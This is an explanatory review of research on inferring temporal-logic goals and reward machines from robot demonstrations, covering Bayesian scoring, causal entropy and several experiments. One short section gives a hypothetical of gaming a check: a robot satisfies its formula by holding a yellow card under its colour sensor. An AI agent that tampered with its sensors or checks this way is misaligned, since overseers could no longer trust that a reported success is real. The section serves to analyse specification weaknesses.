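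An agent's attitude to risk also no longer affects its choices. The square root that made an agent cautious about 5 and 11 units changes nothing here, because the square roots of 0 and 1 are 0 and 1. Bold and cautious agents with the same specification will both choose the plan most likely to satisfy it. They will prefer a plan that succeeds 99 per cent of the time to one that succeeds 98 per cent, even if the first takes a hundred times as long.

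Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues suggest that "win the race" can stand in for "run as fast as possible". This works if the runner has a fixed chance q of losing at each step. If she needs T steps, her chance of winning is (1 − q)ᵀ, which is highest when T is as small as possible. With q at 1 per cent, she wins about 90 per cent of the time with a sprint of ten steps and about 82 per cent with a jog of twenty.

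It works less well if sprinting has a risk of its own. Suppose a sprinter falls in 2 per cent of races. If q is 1 per cent, sprinting is still better, winning 89 per cent of the time against 82 per cent for jogging. But if q is 0.1 per cent, jogging is better, winning 98 per cent of the time against 97 per cent for sprinting. And if the only rival always finishes at step thirty, the runner has no reason to finish before step twenty-nine.

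Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a result that explains this. If an agent has a chance at every step of falling into a dead end with no further rewards, this has the same effect as lowering its discount factor. A chance q of losing the race at each step therefore acts as a discount factor of 1 − q. The goal "win the race" produces speed because the environment already contains a suitable chance of losing, a number the designer would otherwise have put into the reward.

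Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues claim only that such goals can often be recast this way, so these cases limit their reply without refuting it. The cases matter more to an observer than to a designer. An observer who infers "win the race" from watching someone sprint will expect that person to slow down when the competition is weak, and she will be wrong if the person simply wanted to run fast.

### Goals without a time limit

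Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues consider only traces of a fixed length. Much of the work on temporal logic concerns runs that never end, with goals such as "eventually reach the charger" or "never touch lava". Without a time limit, specifications no longer correspond as closely to rewards on an enlarged state, at least for discounted rewards.

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching the charger, with a discount factor of 0.9 per move. A shortcut gets it there in one move with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it stuck forever. A safe route takes ten moves and always works. The expected discounted reward is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for the shortcut and 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, for the safe route. The shortcut therefore maximises the reward, but the safe route maximises the probability of eventually reaching the charger. A discount factor closer to 1 would fix this example, but the problem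 would return if the safe route were long enough. Alur and colleagues prove that, for any discounted reward machine a designer chooses for a goal of this kind, there is an environment in which a policy that maximises the reward is less likely to reach the goal than some other policy.

Using the long-run average reward instead of a discounted total avoids this for "eventually reach" and "never touch", but not for the goal of returning to the charger forever. A robot that keeps returning, but less and less often, satisfies that goal, though its average reward may be no better than that of a robot that has stopped visiting. Alur and colleagues prove that no single reward machine using average reward is right for this goal in every environment.

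A robot may also have to learn how its environment works before it can pursue a goal. Researchers would like such a learner to be "probably approximately correct", meaning that after a certain number of trials it has, with high probability, a policy whose chance of satisfying the goal is close to the best possible. The number of trials may depend on the size of the environment and the accuracy required, but not on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that a temporal-logic goal allows this guarantee if and only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies the goal. Goals that require something to hold "eventually" or "always" don't meet this condition.

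Their argument uses a pair of environments that are almost impossible to tell apart. Imagine a robot in a room with two buttons. One opens a door to the charger and the other opens a trapdoor, but each press works only with a small probability p. A robot that keeps pressing the right button is certain to reach the charger eventually. Until one of the buttons has worked, though, the robot can only guess which is which. The chance that it sees either of them work in N presses is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If the learner may fail with probability at most δ, Yang and colleagues show that it needs at least

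N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

trials. For a failure rate of 10 per cent, that means at least 16 trials when p is one in ten, 1,609 when p is one in a thousand, and about 1.6 million when p is one in a million. Since the robot doesn't know p, no number of trials fixed in advance is enough. Yang and colleagues also ran several existing learning algorithms on problems of this kind and found that the number of samples needed rose steeply as p fell.

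A deadline removes the difficulty. If the robot has twenty presses and p is one in a million, even pressing the right button every time gives it only a 0.002 per cent chance of opening the door. Choosing the wrong button barely lowers that chance, so nearly any policy is close to the best.

Alur and colleagues independently proved that no algorithm offers this kind of guarantee for safety goals. Suppose a robot can stand on either of two ledges above the lava. It never slips on the first, but it slips once in a million steps on the second. Over unlimited time, it is certain to fall into the lava from the second ledge, yet thousands of trial steps could easily look the same on both.

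These results are about learning to achieve a goal the learner already knows. They do not rule out inferring "never touch lava" from demonstrations, and the inference method that Jha and Rushby use assumes a known model of the environment. The results matter if a robot must pursue an inferred goal in an unfamiliar environment. The simplest precaution is to give the goal a time limit, as Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues do. Yang and colleagues list others, including telling the learner the smallest probability of any possible transition.

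### Satisfying a formula by fooling the sensor

A formula about colours captures the intended task only if the colour readings reflect where the robot is. Suppose the robot has an arm and finds a yellow card on the floor. If it holds the card under its colour sensor and stays where it is, the sensor never registers red or blue and registers yellow at least once. The recorded trace then satisfies the whole task: always off red, at least once on yellow, and no charging while wet. If the floor is slippery and the best real route succeeds 95 per cent of the time, a robot that maximises its chance of satisfying the formula will prefer the card, because it always works.

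A numerical reward for yellow would fail in the same way. A designer can define "yellow" as the colour of the tile rather than the sensor's reading, because traces consist of states of the world. The robot with the card then fails the specification. But the program that checks the trace or gives the reward must still get its data from some instrument, and the robot may be able to interfere with that instrument too.

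A formula can also go wrong without any tampering. The drying rule uses blue tiles as a stand-in for wetness. If a pipe leaks onto the robot while it crosses a plain tile, the robot can go straight to the charger and satisfy the rule while still wet.

### Richer conditions, noise and learned symbols

In the language of reward machines, the colour sensor is part of the labelling function. Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues (2026), in *Do It for HER*, object that researchers usually treat this function as a black box, which invites errors, makes it harder to reuse a specification and undermines the readability of the formula. They propose to write the conditions out in the formula itself, in a logic that allows arithmetic and other kinds of data. In their example, a warehouse robot has reached the right object if

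(x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² < r², the object's label is H123, and its weight is less than 10.

A general-purpose solver can then check the condition, so nobody has to write a separate program for "at the object". The full logic is too expressive for a computer to handle reliably, so Olivieri and colleagues use only a part that they can translate into an automaton. A reader can see what "at the object" means, but the values of x, y and the weight must still be supplied.

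Yes-or-no goals also give a learner very little feedback, since it may try for a long time before it satisfies the condition even once. To address this, Olivieri and colleagues reuse each step for every state of the automaton, as Toro Icarte and colleagues do, and also treat some failed attempts as successful attempts at a different goal. Their results suggest that, on continuous control tasks with complex goals, combining the two techniques works better than reusing steps alone.

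Corazza and colleagues deal with noisy rewards in a paper that appeared online in 2025, following a shorter 2022 conference version. In their mining example, the price of ore fluctuates, so the same behaviour might earn 1.07 one day and 1.12 the next. A learner that looks for a reward machine to match these figures exactly will either find none or build a huge one that fits the noise. A stochastic reward machine instead outputs a probability distribution over rewards, and the learner accepts any reward close enough to the predicted average. The method requires a limit on the size of the noise to be given in advance, and the noise must be small enough that different rewards can still be told apart. It helps with fluctuating prices but not with a colour sensor that sometimes mistakes brown for red, because that error is in the facts the machine receives.

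Other researchers try to learn what the symbols mean. Umili and colleagues describe a system that starts with a known temporal rule and learns from raw data, such as images, which observations make each symbol true. In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, Dewidar and Umili (2025) do without the known rule. Their system learns both the automaton and the meaning of its symbols from observations and rewards. They tested it on small navigation tasks in which an agent had to visit certain items, sometimes in a set order and sometimes while avoiding others. The agent received either its coordinates or a small colour image of the grid. The system generally earned more reward than recurrent neural networks, which store history in a form that is hard to interpret, and its advantage was clearest on tasks with items to avoid.

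Dewidar and Umili gave their system the correct number of symbols, which they acknowledge is unrealistic for many real tasks. The system also learned from rewards, which an observer of someone else's behaviour usually doesn't receive. The symbols it learns have no names, so someone would have to go through the images to discover that the third symbol stands for lava.

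## Inferring the condition from demonstrations

To infer a goal from the robot's paths, an observer starts with a candidate class, the set of specifications she is willing to consider. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues look for the most probable candidate. By Bayes' rule, a candidate's probability given the paths is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that a demonstrator with that goal would produce those paths. The researchers give every candidate the same prior, apart from one restriction described below, so the choice depends on how probable the paths are under each candidate.

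### How probable a path is, given a goal

Thousands of paths may reach the charger without touching lava, and all of them satisfy the specification equally well, so the specification doesn't determine which one the agent takes. An observer who assumed a perfect demonstrator would also reject the true specification after a single failure.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use the principle of maximum entropy to get from a goal to a prediction. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally probable. Under the principle, the observer chooses the highest-entropy distribution that fits what she knows, so that she assumes as little as possible beyond the facts. Gleave and Toyer (2022) mention a formal justification in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If an adversary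 can pick the true distribution from all those that fit the facts, this choice minimises the observer's expected loss, where her loss is greater the less probable she thought the actual outcome was.

Suppose the observer assumes only that the demonstrator satisfies the specification with some probability p. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues then approximate the probability of a trace as

P(trace) = w · e^(λφ) / Z

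Here w is the product of the environment's transition probabilities along the trace, and φ is 1 if the trace satisfies the specification and 0 if it does not. The number λ controls how strongly the demonstrator prefers to satisfy the specification, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Both λ and Z drop out. Let W₁ be the sum of w over all traces that satisfy the specification, and W₀ the sum over all the others. Successes must have total probability p and failures 1 − p, so

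p = e^λ · W₁ / Z and 1 − p = W₀ / Z

A successful trace therefore has probability w · p / W₁, and a failed one has probability w · (1 − p) / W₀.

Now compare this with an agent that chooses every move at random. It produces the trace with probability r = w / (W₁ + W₀), and it satisfies the specification with probability q = W₁ / (W₁ + W₀). This q is the random satisfaction rate. Substituting r and q gives the closed form:

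- If the trace satisfies the specification, P(trace) = r · p / q.
- If it does not, P(trace) = r · (1 − p) / (1 − q).

The formula takes each trace's probability under random action and adjusts it only for whether the trace succeeds. If the demonstrator succeeds 90 per cent of the time at something that random action achieves 5 per cent of the time, each successful trace becomes 18 times as probable as under random action, and each failed trace about a tenth as probable.

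This makes the calculation much easier, because the observer needs only two rates for each candidate and doesn't have to work out how an agent would pursue it. But it is a crude model of a purposeful agent. On a floor where moves never fail, a robot that walks straight to the charger and one that wanders first produce equally probable traces. The directness of a path counts as evidence only if a candidate condition depends on it, for instance by including a deadline.

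### The score

Suppose there are n demonstrations and k of them satisfy the candidate. The observer multiplies their probabilities together. The factors r are the same for every candidate, so she can ignore them. She doesn't know p either, but can estimate it as k/n, the observed satisfaction rate. The logarithm of what remains is

score = n · [p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares a coin that lands heads with probability p to one that lands heads with probability q. It is zero when p equals q and grows as they move apart. In the paper's notation, the score is |X| · KL(p ‖ q), where X is the set of demonstrations.

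A candidate can score well because the demonstrated paths satisfy it either more often or less often than random action would. If every path avoids the lava, "never touch red" and "touch red at least once" therefore score equally well. To exclude the second, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues rule out any candidate that the demonstrator satisfies less often than random action does.

Suppose five demonstrations all satisfy two candidates, A and B. Random action satisfies A with probability 0.05 and B with probability 0.4. Since p is 1 for both, each path is 1/0.05 = 20 times as probable under A as under random action, and 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as probable under B. Each path is therefore 8 times as probable under A as under B, and the five together are 8⁵ = 32,768 times as probable.

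The demonstrations don't have to be perfect. The next table shows what happens if some of the five fail A but all satisfy B.

| Demonstrations that satisfy A | Probability under A, relative to random action | Odds between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 3,200,000 | 32,768 to 1 for A |
| 4 of 5 | 13,797 | 141 to 1 for A |
| 3 of 5 | 306 | 3 to 1 for A |
| 2 of 5 | 16 | 6 to 1 for B |

A is so hard to satisfy by accident that three successes out of five are still evidence for it. Jha and Rushby wanted to borrow this tolerance for noise from inverse reinforcement learning.

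*Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, 2022), a doctoral thesis that develops the method further, relates the score to the size principle in research on concept learning. Suppose someone picks the numbers 30, 80 and 50 from 1 to 100. "Multiples of ten" and "even numbers" both fit, but the range contains fifty even numbers and only ten multiples of ten. Each pick therefore favours "multiples of ten" by a factor of 5, and all three together by 125. The same reasoning applies to paths on a floor where moves never fail, because the random satisfaction rate there is proportional to the number of traces that satisfy a specification.

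The random satisfaction rate q also depends on the environment. On a grid without lava, every path avoids lava, so q is 1 and the demonstrations provide no evidence that the robot intends to avoid it. On a grid where lava covers most of the floor, a few safe paths are strong evidence that it does.

### The narrowest condition wins

Suppose the five demonstrations reach the charger after four, six, seven, eight and nine moves, and the candidate class contains "reach the charger within d moves" for every d from 1 to 20. Every deadline of nine or more moves fits all five paths. Random action meets a tight deadline less often than a loose one, so nine scores highest of these. The observer will conclude that the demonstrator had at most nine moves, even if the real limit was twenty.

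The same happens whenever one condition implies another and both fit the same demonstrations. The narrower condition has the lower random satisfaction rate and therefore the higher score. In the extreme case, a candidate requires the robot to follow one of the five demonstrated paths exactly. Four possible moves over twenty steps give about 1.1 trillion sequences, so if moves never fail, random action produces one of the five with a probability of about 5 in 1.1 trillion. The score favors this candidate over candidate A by about 10⁵⁰ to 1, yet it is useless as an account of the goal because it forbids every new path, however sensible.

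Vazquez-Chanlatte acknowledges that likelihood alone overfits in this way. Rewards have the same problem, since in a deterministic world, a reward of 1 for the demonstrated paths and 0 for all others makes exactly those paths optimal. One remedy is to exclude such candidates. Another is a prior that favours short descriptions, where each extra bit in a candidate's description halves its prior probability.

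The prior favours conditions with short descriptions, measured in bits. Each move is one of four and takes two bits, so a list of five twenty-step paths takes 200 bits. The list predicts the demonstrations better than A does by a factor of 10⁵⁰, or about 167 bits, so A is more probable than the list if its own description takes fewer than 33 bits. "Always off red and at least once on yellow" has six symbols when written without brackets. Each symbol is one of four colours or six logical operators and takes four bits, so this formula takes 24 bits and would be more probable than the list. The drying rule has ten symbols and takes 40 bits, so it would be less probable than the list if random paths satisfied it equally often. Ten demonstrations would raise the limit from 33 bits to 76.

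These lengths depend on the set of symbols used, so a prior of this kind still requires a decision about which goals count as simple.

Neither the 2018 paper nor Jha and Rushby use such a prior. Both treat all candidates as equally probable beforehand, so only the choice of candidate class prevents overfitting. A high score doesn't show that an observer has found the right level of detail, because she largely determined that level when she chose the candidates. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia regard good priors as essential for avoiding overfitting and for learning from only one or two demonstrations, but they leave open how to choose them.

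### Using the same fact to speed up the search

The observed satisfaction rate is easy to compute, because checking whether a trace satisfies a condition is easy. The random satisfaction rate is much harder, because computing it amounts to counting all the traces that satisfy the condition, and no efficient general method is known for this kind of problem. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore try to calculate as few random satisfaction rates as possible.

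The preference for narrow conditions reduces computation. If two candidates fit the same number of demonstrations and one implies the other, the observer can discard the wider one without calculating its random satisfaction rate. Among the twenty deadlines, the number of paths that fit changes only at four, six, seven, eight and nine moves, so the observer can find the best deadline with five calculations.

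When every candidate implies the next, as with the deadlines, the observer can find the points of change by binary search. In a chain of a thousand candidates, she needs about ten steps to find each point. Most candidate classes contain pairs in which neither condition implies the other, such as "never touch red" and "reach yellow". The known implications then form a lattice, a branching diagram with "false" at the bottom, "true" at the top, and arrows from narrower conditions to wider ones.

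The search starts at "false" and works upwards one level at a time:

1. Count how many demonstrations satisfy the candidate.
2. If a candidate directly below it satisfies just as many, skip it.
3. Otherwise, calculate its random satisfaction rate and its score, and keep it if the score is the best so far.

The method finds the highest-scoring candidate in the class, but how much computation it saves depends on how many implications hold between candidates. If there are few, the observer has to calculate nearly all the random satisfaction rates. Finding the implications also takes time, though this can be done in parallel, and standard identities of temporal logic would have supplied most of them in the experiment.

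### The 2018 experiment

The experiment used the coloured grid and five demonstrations. The robot already had the condition "always off red and at least once on yellow", and each candidate combined this condition with one new formula. A small grammar generated the new formulas. Each began with "always so far" or "at least once", followed by a simple condition or an if-then, whose parts could use colours, "not", "and" and "since". After the researchers removed the candidates that no path could satisfy, 930 remained. Some were strange, such as the requirement that the robot be wet before it enters lava.

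To calculate a random satisfaction rate, the program first made a rough estimate from simulated random runs. It then computed the exact value with a binary decision diagram, a compressed representation of a yes-or-no function. This took 0.4 seconds on average. The whole search took about 95 seconds and calculated 172 of these rates, about 18 per cent as many as a brute-force search would have needed. The highest-scoring candidate added exactly the drying rule.

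The reported formula contains "has at least once been on blue" inside an if-then, which the printed grammar doesn't allow. This probably makes no difference. If "off blue since brown" also counts as true for a robot that has never been on blue, the rule shortens to "whenever the robot is on yellow, it has been off blue since it was last on brown", which the grammar allows.

Giving the robot the basic task in advance shortened the search and also made the drying rule easier to detect. Suppose a robot acting at random obeys the drying rule in 98 per cent of runs because it rarely reaches the charger. Taken alone, the drying rule would be only about 1.1 times as probable as no goal at all after five successful demonstrations. Now suppose that, among the random runs that do reach the charger and avoid the lava, only half obey the drying rule. Adding the rule to the basic task then halves the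 share of random runs that satisfy the whole condition, so five demonstrations favour the addition by 2⁵, or 32 to 1. These percentages are invented, but in general a rule about how to charge is easier to detect once the observer knows that the robot is trying to charge.

Jha and Rushby repeat the figures of 95 seconds, 172 candidates and 18 per cent. They write that the algorithm inferred the entire formula, including the parts about lava and charging, but do not mention that the robot had those parts from the start. They also describe the search as an exploration of 172 candidates, but 172 is the number of random satisfaction rates the program calculated while searching a class of 930.

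Inferring the entire formula would have been much harder. The formula has three parts, each of which the grammar can express, and there are about 134 million ways to choose three formulas from 930. The method might still find the right combination, but the experiment doesn't test this. It shows only that the method can add a missing rule to a known task on one grid, using a candidate class its designers made with such rules in mind.

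### Mistaking luck for skill

The 2018 formula is systematically wrong when the environment involves chance. Suppose a robot can take either a shortcut, which leads to the charger half the time and into lava the other half, or a safe route, which always leads to the charger. A robot that chooses at random succeeds 75 per cent of the time. The observer assumes that the demonstrator succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

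The formula multiplies the probability of every successful trace by 0.9/0.75 = 1.2 and that of every failed trace by 0.1/0.25 = 0.4. A random robot takes the safe route with probability 0.5, takes the shortcut and succeeds with probability 0.25, and takes the shortcut and fails with probability 0.25. The formula changes these probabilities to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It therefore predicts that the demonstrator takes the shortcut 40 per cent of the time and succeeds in three out of four of those attempts, although the shortcut actually works only half the time, whatever the demonstrator wants.

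A demonstrator who succeeds 90 per cent of the time must be taking the shortcut on only 20 per cent of runs. The formula reaches 90 per cent partly by treating lucky outcomes as more likely than they are. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia describe this as letting the agent's policy depend on future states, which makes the predicted agent too optimistic. On a windy grid, for example, the model discounts the possibility of slipping, so it would not predict that the robot corrects its course after a slip.

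Gleave and Toyer trace a related problem to the definition of entropy. The entropy of a whole trace is the uncertainty in the agent's choices plus the uncertainty in the environment's responses. An agent can't control how the environment responds to an action, but it can choose actions with unpredictable results. Maximising the total therefore favours those actions, including risky ones. Suppose one button always leads to the same room, and another leads to either of two rooms with equal probability. If nothing else distinguishes them, maximising the total predicts that the agent will press the second button two-thirds of the time. The 2018 formula avoids this bias because it weights each trace by its transition probabilities, but it can still overestimate how often chance favours the demonstrator.

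The solution is to maximise causal entropy, which counts only the uncertainty in the agent's choices, given what the agent knows when it makes each choice. Vazquez-Chanlatte compares it to describing a race live. A live commentator must report the runners' positions as they change, whereas someone who already knows how the race will unfold can describe it more briefly. Like the commentator, a demonstrator cannot use information about slips that have not happened yet. The 2018 formula is still adequate when moves never fail, because the two kinds of entropy then lead to the same predictions. It is also adequate if the agent fixes all its moves in advance and ignores what happens along the way.

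### Working backwards from the end

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia calculate the causal model's predictions by working backwards from the end of each possible trace. They assign a value V to each point where the agent has to choose, and a value Q to each action it could take there:

- At the end of a trace, V is θ if the trace satisfies the specification and 0 if it does not.
- The Q of an action is the average of V over its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
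- At a choice, V = ln(sum of e^Q over all available actions).

The agent then takes each action with probability e^(Q − V), so an action with a slightly lower Q is slightly less probable, and one with a much lower Q is very improbable. This is a "soft" version of the rule in ordinary planning, where V is the highest Q.

θ measures how reliably the agent pursues its goal. When θ is zero, the agent acts at random, and as θ increases, it comes closer to acting perfectly. The chance of satisfying the specification rises with θ, so a binary search can find the θ that gives the required satisfaction rate. In the shortcut example, Q is θ for the safe route and θ/2 for the shortcut. At θ = 2.77, e^Q is 16 for the safe route and 4 for the shortcut, so the agent takes the shortcut with probability 4/20, which is the correct 20 per cent.

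The observer calculates the probability of a demonstration by multiplying the probabilities of the agent's actions and of the environment's responses. Each move therefore counts as evidence, as does whether the whole demonstration succeeded. If a robot heads for the charger and the wind blows it into lava, its moves still suggest that it was trying to reach the charger.

Apart from some technical exceptions, scoring success and failure with any two different numbers gives the same predictions as scoring them 1 and 0, because the observer adjusts θ to match the satisfaction rate. This removes one of the arbitrary choices in designing an ordinary reward.

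### Compressing the tree of histories

Since a specification may depend on everything that has happened, the backward calculation has to treat each history separately. With four moves and two possible outcomes for each, the number of histories grows eightfold at every step, reaching about a billion after ten steps and about a billion billion after twenty.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia compress the tree of histories for each candidate into a decision diagram. They merge branches that have identical futures. For example, two wet robots on the same tile with the same number of steps left have the same prospects, however they got there. They also remove choices that make no difference. After a robot has touched lava, it can no longer satisfy "always off red", so they collapse the rest of the branch into a single failure.

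The calculation needs a small correction for removed choices. If four actions all have the same Q, the formula for V gives that value plus ln 4, so the program adds ln 4 for every removed choice among four actions. Removed chance outcomes need no correction, because the average of equal values is the same value.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia prove that, for a given environment and a given automaton that checks the specification, the diagram grows at most linearly with the number of steps. In the full tree, the number of histories grows exponentially. The guarantee is useful only if the automaton is small. Three states are enough for the drying rule, but in the worst case the automaton has to record the whole history, and its size then grows exponentially too.

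In the experiment, the diagram for the full task had 577 nodes, while the full tree had about a billion histories. The program built the diagram in 1.6 seconds. Even a direct calculation that listed every combination of tile, action and time step would have needed 2,560 entries for each state of the automaton.

### The 2019 results

The 2019 experiment used an eight-by-eight grid of tiles, on which the robot had a 1/32 chance of slipping left on each move. It had ten steps to complete the full task, including the drying rule. The program received six demonstrations, with no labels showing which had succeeded. Five satisfied the task. In the sixth, the robot kept slipping left and could not dry off in time.

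Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia compared "no goal", under which the robot acts at random, with every combination of the three parts of the task. The table gives the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the demonstrations are under each combination than under "no goal".

| Candidate | Log likelihood relative to no goal |
|---|---|
| No goal | 0 |
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 |
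| Avoid lava and recharge | 4 |
| Avoid lava and don't recharge while wet | −2 |
| Recharge and don't recharge while wet | 15 |
| All three | 27 |

The true task ranks first despite the failed demonstration, and the task without the lava rule ranks second. Their log-likelihoods differ by 12, so the demonstrations are about 160,000 times as probable under the true task.

Under the causal model, a candidate scores below zero if it makes the behaviour less likely than random action would. The 2018 score cannot be negative when the observer estimates p from the demonstrations, so even the worst candidate scores as well as having no goal. A robot that cared only about avoiding lava would have no reason to go near it on a slippery floor, which may explain the −22 for that rule alone. The risk makes more sense if the robot also wants to reach the charger.

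The lava rule and the drying rule, two of the three parts of the true task, each score below zero on their own, so an observer who tested rules individually and kept only those with positive scores would discard both. Yet adding the drying rule to "avoid lava and recharge" raises the score from 4 to 27, and adding the lava rule to the other two raises it from 15 to 27.

In a separate test with a single demonstration, a robot tried to reach a yellow tile without touching red but failed because the wind pushed it off course. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia assumed a satisfaction rate of 0.9 and a slip probability of 1/32. Under the causal model, the true goal was more than three times as probable as "avoid lava", "recharge" or no goal. The 2018 model gave log likelihoods, relative to no goal, of −2.83 for "avoid lava", −3.16 for "recharge" and −3.17 for the true goal.

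The older model ranks the goals this way because it multiplies the probability of a failed trace by (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is 0.1/(1 − q) here. The harder a goal is to satisfy by accident, the smaller q is, and the more a failure counts against that goal. The true goal is the hardest of the three and comes last, though only just behind "recharge". More importantly, all three rank below the hypothesis that the robot has no goal, so an observer using this model would conclude that the robot was probably wandering at random. The causal model's margin of three to one is not large either, but it comes from only one failed attempt.

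The causal model also weakens the preference for narrow conditions. In the table, "avoid lava and recharge" scores slightly lower than "recharge" alone, although it is narrower. Vazquez-Chanlatte explains that when outcomes depend on chance, a good candidate has to make the demonstrator's moves look necessary but not reckless. Removing paths from the specification makes the moves look more necessary, while adding paths makes them look less risky. A very narrow goal can therefore score lower than a broader one, because a sensible agent with that goal would not have taken such risks. The causal model doesn't help on a floor where moves never fail, and Vazquez-Chanlatte still uses a prior that favours short descriptions.

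The improvement rules out the shortcut that made the 2018 search fast. In that search, an observer could discard any wider condition that fitted the same number of demonstrations as a narrower one. This is no longer safe, because the wider condition may now have the higher score. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia tested only the eight candidates in the table, which they had chosen themselves, and left open how a program should decide which candidates to try.

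## Other methods and the search through possible goals

In the 2019 test, the researchers supplied all eight candidates. A program that has to find its own candidates must search many more possibilities. An automaton with four states that reads four colours needs a next state for every pairing of state and colour, which allows 4¹⁶ possibilities. Each state also either counts as success or doesn't, which multiplies the total by 2⁴. That makes about 69 billion automata, though many are the same automaton with its states renumbered. With five states, there are about 3 quadrillion. The number of formulas also grows exponentially with their length.

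Labelled examples, which are paths marked as successes or failures, rule out some automata, but infinitely many agree with any finite list. Programs therefore usually look for the smallest one. *L*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1978 result by E. Mark Gold that this problem is NP-hard when size means the number of states. This means that no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. But typical cases can be much easier. Many programs translate the problem into a logical formula and use a SAT solver to look for a way to make the formula true. In practice, this often finds small automata efficiently.

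Demonstrations usually carry less information than labelled examples, because they are not marked as successful or unsuccessful and rarely include failures. An observer can compensate by making assumptions about how the demonstrator behaves, and the methods below differ mainly in which assumptions they use.

### Counting the steps that break a rule

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, assume that a demonstrator breaks its own rule less than an agent acting at random would. They measure violations with a violation cost, which is the smallest number of steps one would have to delete from a path to make the rest satisfy the formula, with later steps counting for less than earlier ones.

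Suppose the rule is "always off red" and each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. A robot that touches red only on its third and fourth steps has a violation cost of 0.81 + 0.73 = 1.54. A robot that stays on red forever from the third step has a violation cost of 8.1. A yes-or-no score would treat these two robots alike.

The observer can apply this measure to what happened or to what the demonstrator was trying to do. The state-based version scores the states that the demonstrator passed through. The action-based version calculates the expected violation cost of an agent that chooses actions as the demonstrator did in each situation, and acts at random where there are no observations. Both versions then subtract the cost of acting at random from the start.

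A small experiment called SlimChance shows why this choice matters. At each step, an agent can either try or not try to bring about a good state, and trying works only 1 per cent of the time. Its goal is "always good". The agent tried at every step of three ten-step demonstrations, but the good state occurred in only one of them. The state-based version found the correct formula in just 2 of 20 runs. In the other 18, it returned "always false", which nothing can satisfy but which had almost exactly the same score as the correct formula. The action-based version found "always good" in all 20 runs. Like the causal model in the previous section, it counts attempts that failed through bad luck as evidence of the demonstrator's goal.

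The search uses genetic programming. It starts with 100 formulas, recombines and alters them over 50 generations, and favours those that explain the behaviour well or are short. Kasenberg and Scheutz restricted it to formulas that begin with "always". The program can return several formulas, because it keeps every one for which it has found no alternative that is both shorter and a better explanation.

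In SlimChance, this tolerance kept the correct answer, "always good", among the results. Some runs also returned "at every step, good now or good at the next step", which scored about twice as well, presumably because one lucky success covers two steps. "Always good" was kept because it is shorter. Someone still has to decide how much more explanatory power justifies an extra symbol.

The second experiment involved a vacuum-cleaning robot in an environment with 77 states. The researchers gave the robot a formula about vacuuming until the room was clean. The program never returned that formula, but in all 20 runs it returned "the room is always clean" and "the room is always eventually clean". Kasenberg and Scheutz say that "always clean" is arguably the better description, because it is shorter and produces the same behaviour. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict this robot, but less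 so if it is to find out what the designers wanted.

The action-based version took about nine hours on this problem, compared with about six minutes on SlimChance. Kasenberg and Scheutz call it intractable for much larger environments. They also concede that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could recover a suitable reward in both experiments, probably faster. Their experiments show that the method can work, but not that it works better than inferring a reward.

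### Filling in a template

Fixing the general form of the goal can make the search manageable. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, consider only goals made of three kinds of condition: some things must always hold, some subtasks must eventually happen, and some subtasks must come before others. The program chooses which conditions from a prepared list belong to the task.

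These templates suit many household and factory jobs, but they don't fit the drying rule. An ordering condition such as "no yellow until brown" applies only until the first visit to brown. A robot that goes from brown to blue to yellow satisfies it and is still wet when it charges. An engineer could add "not charging while wet" to the list of conditions that might always have to hold, but then she would have worked out the rule herself.

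Shah and colleagues use Bayes' rule, as in the previous section, but need no model of the environment. In place of the random satisfaction rate, they assume that every combination of true and false among a formula's conditions is equally probable. A formula with five conditions has 2⁵ = 32 combinations, only one of which satisfies it. Each condition added to the formula therefore doubles the probability of a demonstration that satisfies them all.

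This is convenient when nobody knows how the environment works, but it can count accidents as evidence. For example, on a grid without lava, five demonstrations would favour adding "avoid lava" by 2⁵, or 32 to 1. The 2018 method would correctly treat them as no evidence for that condition.

The program explores the possible formulas by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each formula roughly in proportion to its probability. It uses 10,000 samples to build a probability distribution over formulas, so the observer can see how confident to be and what the main alternatives are.

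In the largest test with human demonstrators, six people gave a total of 71 demonstrations of setting a dinner table. A motion-capture system tracked eight pieces of tableware and the demonstrators' wrists. The correct rules were to keep both wrists away from a centrepiece, put out whatever the meal required, and place the large plate before the small plate and the small plate before the bowl.

The result depended on which orderings the researchers considered likely beforehand. With a prior that favoured separate chains of subtasks, the correct formula was always among the five most probable. With a prior that allowed branching orders, the most probable formula after all 71 demonstrations contained an extra rule that the fork must be placed before the spoon. Nobody had asked for this order, but people happened to follow it in all but four demonstrations.

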